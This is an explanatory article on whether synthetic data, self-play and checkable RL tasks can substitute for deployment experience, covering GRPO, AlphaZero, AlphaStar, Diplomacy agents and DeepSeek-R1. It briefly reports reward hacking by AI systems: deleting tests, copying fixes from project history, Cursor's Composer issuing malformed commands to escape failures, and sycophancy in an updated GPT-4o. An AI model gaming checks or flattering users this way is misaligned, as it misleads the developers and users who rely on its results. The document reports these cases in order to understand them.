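# Can synthetic data, self-play and checkable training tasks replace experience from deployment?

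## What does deployment teach an AI system, and what could take its place?

An AI system learns from examples and from practice. Its developer can collect text that people wrote, demonstrations that experts recorded and, once a product has users, records of how they use it. The developer can also generate training material by having models write text, letting a system play games against itself, or setting exercises that a computer program marks. Deployment experience is what a developer learns from real use of its system, through usage records, corrections by users and the results of actions in the world. Researchers disagree about how much of this experience developers can replace with material they generate themselves, and their forecasts of how fast AI will improve depend heavily on the answer.

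### The vocabulary of training, by way of one bug

Suppose a web shop's code produces wrong delivery dates in leap years, and a developer wants an AI system to learn to repair mistakes like this. The system's core is a model, here a neural network. The network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as a reply. Training changes the weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, including computer code. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, next tunes the model on good responses from people or other models, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score, called the reward.

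To apply RL to the bug, the developer freezes a copy of the shop's code at a moment when the leap-year test fails. The model becomes an agent when the developer gives it tools to read files, edit them and run commands. One complete attempt at the repair is called a rollout. When the agent stops, a program called the verifier runs the tests to decide whether the attempt succeeded. The instruction, frozen code, tools and verifier together make up an environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give a bug repair like this one as their first example, though they note that people in the industry distinguish "environment" from "task" in different ways. RL that takes its reward from a verifier instead of human preference is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

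Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and two pass. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task under a method that compares attempts, because the results are all the same. The order and difficulty of the tasks, called the curriculum, therefore have to be chosen carefully.

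A passing test does not guarantee that the agent has repaired the shop's code. The agent might delete the test. It might also copy the repair from a later version of the code in the project's history, which one of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned about. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what its designers wanted to measure.

Today's models have low sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of data to acquire a skill, far more than a person does. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A student works through a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model in RL may make hundreds or thousands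 of rollouts on each task. Patel grants that developers can afford this because they can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, but they still need a source for that much practice.

### What a developer learns from use

Records of users' conversations are one source of feedback from deployment. A user who writes back that the date is still wrong is unintentionally grading the previous answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that compares the model's original answer with the one it would have given had it known the user's reply, and trains the model on the difference. Applied to WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the method improved results on standard tests of instruction-following and did not degrade the model's other abilities.

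Ratings are a cruder record, and OpenAI has had trouble with them. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then in ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users sometimes approve of answers that do them no good. The episode is also evidence for the value of deployment. Before the release, OpenAI's own tests generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well. Only a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the fault became clear after a weekend of wide use.

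Corrections carry more information than ratings because the user supplies a better answer as well as a verdict. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on corrections made by developers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the developer has moved on, it takes whatever code is now between those two passages as the answer the model should have given. By then the developer has often added many further lines, so a second model trims the text to the piece needed at the time of the suggestion. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, a large gain, though acceptance measures usefulness more than correctness. Performance kept improving as they added data. They attribute this to what users put into the final code that the model lacked, such as knowledge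 of the particular field and unstated constraints.

The results of an agent's work come one at a time. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, describe the situation formally. Tasks arrive in a stream, and on each the agent makes one live attempt, receives one piece of feedback and may then update itself before the next. In training it could have tried the leap-year bug a thousand times, whereas a customer looks at one repair and gets on with the day. To measure what the agent gains, Tan and colleagues compare it with a frozen copy of itself that meets the same tasks. If *u*ₜ is the usefulness of the learning agent's work on task *t*, and *b*ₜ that of the frozen copy, then the value of learning over *T* tasks is the expected average difference:

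*J* = (1/*T*) Σ E[*u*ₜ − *b*ₜ]

They note that a single graded attempt may show that a result was poor without showing what a better attempt would have looked like. They therefore have the agent repeat the task afterwards in saved copies of the workspace and score the repeats itself, using the user's one verdict as a guide. This produced larger improvements than the other methods they tried, including learning from live attempts alone. The method already partly replaces deployment, since the agent practises in copies and needs only one verdict from the user. Their experiment also partly replaced deployment, because a model with a hidden list of criteria played the user.

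Some of what an AI system could learn in a workplace is hardly recorded anywhere. The people who run the web shop may know that the warehouse ignores delivery dates in the week before Christmas, and may never have written it down. Much of this know-how is contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most jobs the available text consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, with no record of the steps. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. Programmers also share their code in a public archive, but Reed notes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no similar archive of how founders negotiate investment. An assistant working in a company can pick up some of this unrecorded know-how from the requests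 and complaints it receives.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the coding tool Cursor retrains its model, Composer, on users' reactions in a cycle of about five hours. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks that nothing has got worse and releases the result. In a trial against the previous version, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains were modest, and training on real use did not eliminate reward hacking. The training system at first discarded any attempt in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers now count such commands as failures.

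### Three substitutes

Synthetic data is training material that a model or program produces, rather than material recorded from people or the world. For the bug-fixing agent, a developer might ask a strong model to write ten thousand short programs, plant a mistake in each and explain the repair. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes having a model produce a large supply of mathematics problems with answers, keeping those that check out, and training future models on them. Companies also train small models on the output of large ones, which is a cheap way to pass on abilities the large model already has.

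In self-play, a model supplies its own opponents or problems. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess with four hours of this training. Code repair has no opponent, so researchers applying self-play to language models divide the work between a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which tries to solve them. For example, the proposer might break a working program, and the solver would then try to get the tests passing again. With a suitable reward, the problems grow harder as the solver improves, and no person has to write them.

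RL in environments with verifiers extends the leap-year exercise to other kinds of work. Barber and Denain describe a copy of the Airbnb website where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel where a program compares the agent's table with a reference solution. Where no exact verifier exists, developers may have a judge model grade the work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. An agent can repeat tasks like these as often as the computing budget allows, and its failures don't harm customers. However, these copies reproduce people badly. Jackson and colleagues, who train Composer both in simulated environments and on live use, find the user much harder to simulate than the user's computer.

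These methods overlap. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel calls RL a kind of synthetic data generation, since a developer uses computing power to find attempts that a verifier accepts and then trains the model to produce more like them. All of the methods also need a way to tell good work from bad. In deployment, customers or real-world results provide it. A laboratory has to use the rules of a game, a program or another model, and this is much easier to arrange for arithmetic than for a legal negotiation. Contingent information is a separate difficulty, because a laboratory can build the warehouse's Christmas habits into an environment only after somebody has found out about them.

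### Quantity, quality and coverage

Developers can be short of data in different ways, and the substitutes do not help equally with each. Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, September 2026) distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, a division he credits to Herbie Bradley. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it already has, such as more Wikipedia articles or more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. When quality is lacking, the data teach the right skills but at too low a standard; experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems would help, and so would removing the poor material. When coverage is lacking, the knowledge or skill does not appear in the data at all. Davidson's examples are operating factory machinery and, more subtly, building a financial model in Excel, where a developer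 may have many finished models but no record of the steps an analyst took to make one.

For the bug-fixing agent, another ten thousand date errors would add quantity, and harder bugs with carefully explained repairs would add quality. Examples of deciding whether to repair the live site at once or wait until the sale ends, with an anxious shop owner on the phone, would add coverage. A laboratory with a good verifier can produce almost as many examples as it wants and can often improve their quality. The case for deployment is strongest for coverage, although developers can pay for some of that too. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. Davidson cites this as an improvement in quality, but it would also extend coverage for a developer that had only seen the finished spreadsheets.

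### What depends on the answer

A software intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability driven by AI improving AI software, without growth in computing hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts with AI systems that can fully automate AI research and development. Such systems would find better algorithms, which would yield better systems, and the cycle would repeat. Davidson points out in the Forethought report that fixed hardware also limits the data, because a company cannot keep multiplying the amount it trains on without more computing power.

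If the substitutes are good enough, this cycle could run inside one company's data centres, and the rest of the world might notice little until late. If they are not, progress in most fields will depend on how quickly customers, factories and hospitals adopt AI systems and send back results. AI research is unusual because a laboratory does this work itself. It can watch its models fail at research and build exercises from the failures without releasing anything, but it cannot do the same for nursing or running a factory.

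This question is already practical because people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and many employees no longer believe that the strongest can be released safely. One unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude has already helped a mathematician at the company prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. If a model is kept internal, researchers use it and it runs in test environments, but few ordinary customers use it. Its successors would therefore have to learn from laboratory-made experience, the company's own work, and the records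 of weaker models that the public does use.

Davidson expects a shortage of real-world data to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because AI systems doing AI research would devise learning methods that need little such data. Reed expects AI to become capable in most fields outside programming only as companies use it there and collect the results.

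## Why did self-play work so well in board games?

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is the clearest case of a system that learned its whole skill in a laboratory. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Earlier AlphaGo programs had begun by imitating human experts, and one beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it overtook its predecessors within days.

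### How the program teaches itself

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position *s* and outputs a probability *p* for every move and a prediction *v* of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights are random at first, so both outputs are uninformative.

Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tries out continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move *a* with the highest value of

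*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *k* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*,*b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*))

*N* is the number of times the search has tried a move, and the sum runs over all the moves *b* available in the position. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that followed the move, *P* is the probability the network gives it, and *k* sets how much the search explores. The first part favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages of all the moves that led there. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, *π*. The program chooses its move from these probabilities, then does the same for the other side.

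When the game is over, the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. Every position from the game becomes a training example, with *π* and *z* as the right answers. Training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce a quantity called the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If the network gave a position +0.4 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

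Suppose the network gives a tempting capture a probability of 70% and a quiet defensive move 10%. The search finds that the capture loses a large group of stones a few moves later, and it uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations (75%) on the defence. Training then moves the network's probability for the defence from 10% towards 75%. The next search starts from this better estimate and can use its simulations to examine the moves that follow. Some simulations also reach the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result, so accurate evaluations can spread back from the last moves towards the opening.

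The search makes play much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network scored 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used the search. In every round, therefore, the network was learning from a player much stronger than itself. However, *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) points out that the method does not guarantee better moves when the number of simulations is small. A later version, which uses a technique called Gumbel to choose which moves to examine, does have this guarantee, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for small search budgets.

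### Games, hardware and results

DeepMind then generalised the method into AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost identical settings. The chess and shogi match results below come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). The numbers of training games for both games come from an earlier version of the work, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

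| Program | Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Go | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero | Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |

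AlphaGo Master, whose training began with human games, beat leading professionals 60–0 online. The champion programs Stockfish and Elmo relied on evaluation rules that experts had refined. In Go, AlphaZero trained for 13 days and won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

AlphaZero's training used nearly all of its hardware to produce experience, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips playing games and only 16, of a newer generation, adjusting the network. The chess run generated about 1,360 games a second. Somebody who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaZero played about 240 times that many in nine hours. It needed a lot of games to learn, but it could generate them so quickly that this hardly mattered.

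Self-play produced a stronger Go player than training on human games did. Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer variations that people hadn't known. It learned "ladders", a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, only late in its training. AlphaGo Zero could learn much of what people knew about Go without studying their games because that knowledge follows from the rules.

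### What board games provide for free

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, which also serve as a perfect simulator. They determine the position that follows any move, and computing it takes very little work. The program can restart as often as needed, and its search can return to the same position 1,600 times before choosing a move, whereas a self-driving car on a real street can't go back to an earlier moment and try a different action.

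Board games also have a clear winner, although scoring took some care even in Go. People stop playing once they agree on who owns which territory, and the usual ways of counting can be unclear if a game stops before the borders are settled. The researchers therefore trained the program with a scoring rule that a computer can apply to any final position. Self-play for language models has a similar requirement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that it works well where a program can check the answers and is prone to collapse elsewhere.

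Finally, the opponent is always at the right level. A beginner who only plays grandmasters loses every game, and learns as little from them as the bug-fixing agent does when all eight attempts fail. In self-play, a program wins about half the time and its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does, so nobody has to design a curriculum. DeepMind (2017) describes the quality of the games rising with each round of training.

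Researchers have managed without some of these advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that MuZero, one of AlphaZero's successors, learns its own model of how positions change, so it can plan without being told the rules. It still needs to learn from real games with real results.

### StarCraft: when good strategies are hard to find

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of what the other is doing. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how DeepMind first trained its program, AlphaStar, to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.

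In their example of why this was necessary, a program has learned to fight well with ground troops. Aircraft might work even better, but the program would lose more often until it had built the right factories and learned to fly. Random variation is very unlikely to produce that whole sequence, so the program stays with ground troops. Throughout training, AlphaStar therefore received a penalty for straying from its starting point, a model that imitated human play, and sometimes a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

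Choosing opponents was also a problem. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, so a program that plays only its latest self can cycle through the same strategies. The researchers built a league in which the main agents played against past versions as well as current ones, and other agents, called exploiters, trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. Twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 chips each, and the league accumulated almost 900 distinct players. Imitation alone had put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and league training raised it above 99.8%.

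In a smaller experiment, on one map and with limited training, Vinyals and colleagues removed all the human data. The program's Elo rating fell from 1,540 to 149, on a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. This is strong evidence that self-play alone did not explore enough, at least with that algorithm and amount of computing.

Later work suggests that such help is not always necessary. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos used self-play and search to defeat the most decorated human player of Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play,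 a reward only for winning or losing, and four graphics processors for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Both games are simpler than StarCraft, but self-play can evidently succeed in games that involve hidden information and long-range planning. Human games helped AlphaStar reach strong strategies sooner, but those strategies were strong because of the game's rules, so better algorithms or more computing might find them without human games.

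### Diplomacy: when the other players have habits

Human games have a different role in Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe, each trying to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack. Nobody starts with enough force to win alone, so players have to cooperate for a while with people they may later betray. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

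Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player version, France against Austria, where it averaged 87% against leading human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. They then trained DORA for the full seven-player game and placed one agent at a table with six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, had learned from human games.

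| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent with self-play added to human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent with self-play added to human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was a capable player, since a lone SearchBot among six DORAs hardly scored at all. It could also score against agents with human habits, getting 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker agent trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). The most telling result is that the same method, run twice with different random starting weights, produced two DORAs that could not work with each other.

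Bakhtin and colleagues trace this to how players coordinate. If two allies attack a third country, one unit must attack and the other must support that exact attack. Either ally could take either role, and either arrangement works well once everybody expects it. An agent that expects the opposite arrangement issues orders that do not match its ally's, and the attack fails.

### Why it matters which equilibrium the others play

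Game theory explains why the two-player and seven-player results differ. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value *V*. The first player has a strategy *x*\* that gains at least *V* on average against any opponent, and the second has a strategy *y*\* that limits the first player's average gain to *V*. Together these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a balanced game *V* is zero, so a player using *x*\* does not lose on average to any opponent.

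It also doesn't matter which equilibrium a program learns. If one player uses *x*₁ from one equilibrium and the other uses *y*₂ from another, the result *u*(*x*₁, *y*₂) is at least *V* because of *x*₁ and at most *V* because of *y*₂, so it is exactly *V*. Two programs trained separately can therefore play each other without either being at a disadvantage because they learned different equilibria.

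Now suppose two allies must each choose plan A or plan B, and each gains 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. But if one player has learned A and the other B, both get nothing, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy. The full game of Diplomacy contains many choices like this. It is also zero-sum across its seven players, but with more than two players, some can gain together at the expense of the rest, and the two-player guarantee no longer holds. Self-play can still do well without the guarantee, as it has in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

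Even with two players, the guarantee applies to a true equilibrium, which trained programs only approximate. Bakhtin and colleagues' two-player DORA beat the best human players, but an opponent they trained specifically to exploit it won about 90% of the time.

More computing power would bring a self-play program closer to equilibrium in a two-player game, but it would not be enough for a program in a seven-player game to learn which conventions the other players follow. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this holds even with infinite computing power and memory. Their clearest example is language, because agents that invented a way of communicating through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

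Their remedy was to keep self-play but tie it to human conduct. They trained a model *τ* to imitate people's moves, then had each simulated player *i* maximise

*u*ᵢ(*π*) − *λ*ᵢ · *D*(*π*ᵢ ‖ *τ*ᵢ)

where *π* now stands for the players' strategies and *D* measures how far a player's strategy departs from the human model. With a large *λ* the player acts much as people do, and with a small one it mainly pursues the score. In training, the researchers mixed players with different values of *λ*. The finished agent, Diplodocus, used a small *λ* for most of its own moves while expecting more human conduct from others.

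DORA, two versions of Diplodocus and a fourth agent were tested in 200 games, each with one agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent. One version of Diplodocus had an average score of 27% and ranked first of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. DORA had an average score of 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between it and DORA is large. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

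Self-play finds what follows from the rules. Other people's habits don't follow from the rules, so a system has to learn them from people, but it can do so with modest contact. Diplodocus learned the conventions from records of past human games and gained most of its strength by practising against simulated players. It faced no live human opponents until the tournament.

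## How does training on checkable tasks make a language model more capable?

The rules of Go determine who has won a game. Similarly, an answer key can show whether a mathematics problem has been solved, and a set of tests can check a computer program, so a language model can practise on these tasks much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because somebody wins every game, but a language model that began with random words would practically never solve a problem, so it would have no successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) therefore starts with a model that has already trained on an enormous amount of human text. Researchers disagree about how much the practice adds to what the model learned from that text.

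### Learning from eight attempts

A common method for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score, called its advantage, that depends on how it did compared with the others. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

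*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the leap-year bug example, two of eight attempts pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failed one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training encourages a rare success more strongly than a common one.

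Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent opens the right file, finds the faulty line and then mistypes the repair, training makes all three steps less likely. This matters less over thousands of attempts, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

GRPO also limits how far the model moves at once. Let *ρ* be the probability of an attempt under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Training maximises the average over the group of

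min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*) − *β* · *D*

The "clip" function holds *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*. Once a successful attempt has become more likely by the factor 1 + *ε*, the same result gives no further gain for making it more likely. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, has to train a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO does not need this second network because it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

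### Why difficulty has to match ability

The formula shows why a group of attempts that all fail or all pass teaches nothing: every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* attempts gives no signal is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

If a model solves a problem half the time, the chance that eight attempts all get the same score is less than 1%. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, the chance is about 92% (roughly 0.99⁸). The developer then pays for eight attempts that usually provide no training signal. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the samples in GRPO had zero advantage.

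Larger groups of attempts help, but they soon require a lot of compute. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) show in *Explorer-Zero* that as problems get harder, the group has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For an even chance of at least one success, a developer needs 69 attempts when *p* is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Partial credit is another remedy. If the verifier can detect that one failed attempt completed three stages of a task and another only one, their rewards differ and the model can learn from both.

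Choosing better problems usually takes less compute. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) use programs that generate exercises at adjustable levels of difficulty, such as sorting longer and longer lists of numbers. When the model gets 90% of the hardest current exercises right, the program adds a harder level. More of the model's attempts were informative with this method than with a fixed range of difficulty. A Go program that plays against itself automatically has a well-matched opponent, but in RLVR somebody has to match the problems to the model's ability or have another model set them.

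### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek gave the first detailed public account of how much this kind of training could improve a model. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied RL without first showing it any worked solutions. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

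The model received a reward when a program found that its final answer matched the correct one or that its code passed tests, and a further reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale reinforcement learning.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. When it answered each question several times and gave its most frequent answer, it scored 86.7%. During training, its solutions became much longer, its use of the word "wait" rose abruptly at one point, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. Training didn't reward these habits directly, but it made them more common because they helped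 the model reach correct answers.

RL may not have created the habits, though. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's training text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, including many answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web. They say this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese midway. Its successor, DeepSeek-R1, combined RL with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several further rounds of training. It scored 79.8% on the same examination and 75% on the 2025 one. The 2025 examination appeared after the model's training, so memorised questions cannot account for the result.

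DeepSeek used less RL on tasks whose results were hard or slow to check. It left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness was hard to determine. It did little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and the model improved little on those tasks. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable automatic check, it relied on examples prepared by people and limited RL to a few hundred steps, because longer training against a model of human preferences led to reward hacking.

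### Does RL create ability or make it reliable?

An increase from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now consistently solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

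An invented test with two problems shows how a model can improve by one measure and get worse by the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from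 26.1% to 42.5% during RL while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They concluded that RLVR was selecting from reasoning the base model could already produce. Training on solutions from a stronger model did let the smaller model solve problems it could not solve before.

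An early reply was that the models had not had enough RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, as a 2025 project called ProRL had claimed. But more of the same training eventually stops helping much. Zeng and colleagues started with a ProRL model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours. Continuing its original training raised its average score on six tests by 0.49 percentage points, while training on 400 kinds of exercise with adjustable difficulty raised it by 3.37 points with less than a third of the compute. These average scores don't show whether the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it, but they show how much a long run depends on a supply of suitable problems.

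In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrowing to an intermediate stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL at different points. When they applied RL after the imitation stage, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell, as in the earlier work. When they applied RL directly to the base model, both rose. In one early version, trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 on school-level problems rose from about 2% to about 18%.

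This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the narrowing. A likelier reason for the difference is how much each model had left to learn. Bansal and colleagues' small model was weak to begin with, and they allowed it at most 32 attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this idea with a model trained on artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. RL improved pass@128 only when the practice problems were slightly beyond what the model could do reliably. It never improved pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations, but practising on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved it on those and on problems with up to 20.

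### RL needs a first success

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. A model may know every step of a task and still never combine them. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around after nine so that nine becomes two. The models learned both operations almost perfectly, and Qu then used GRPO to train them on problems that combined two to four operations. Before the GRPO training, some of the models had seen worked examples of combined operations.

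| Model | Combined examples seen before RL | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@64, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
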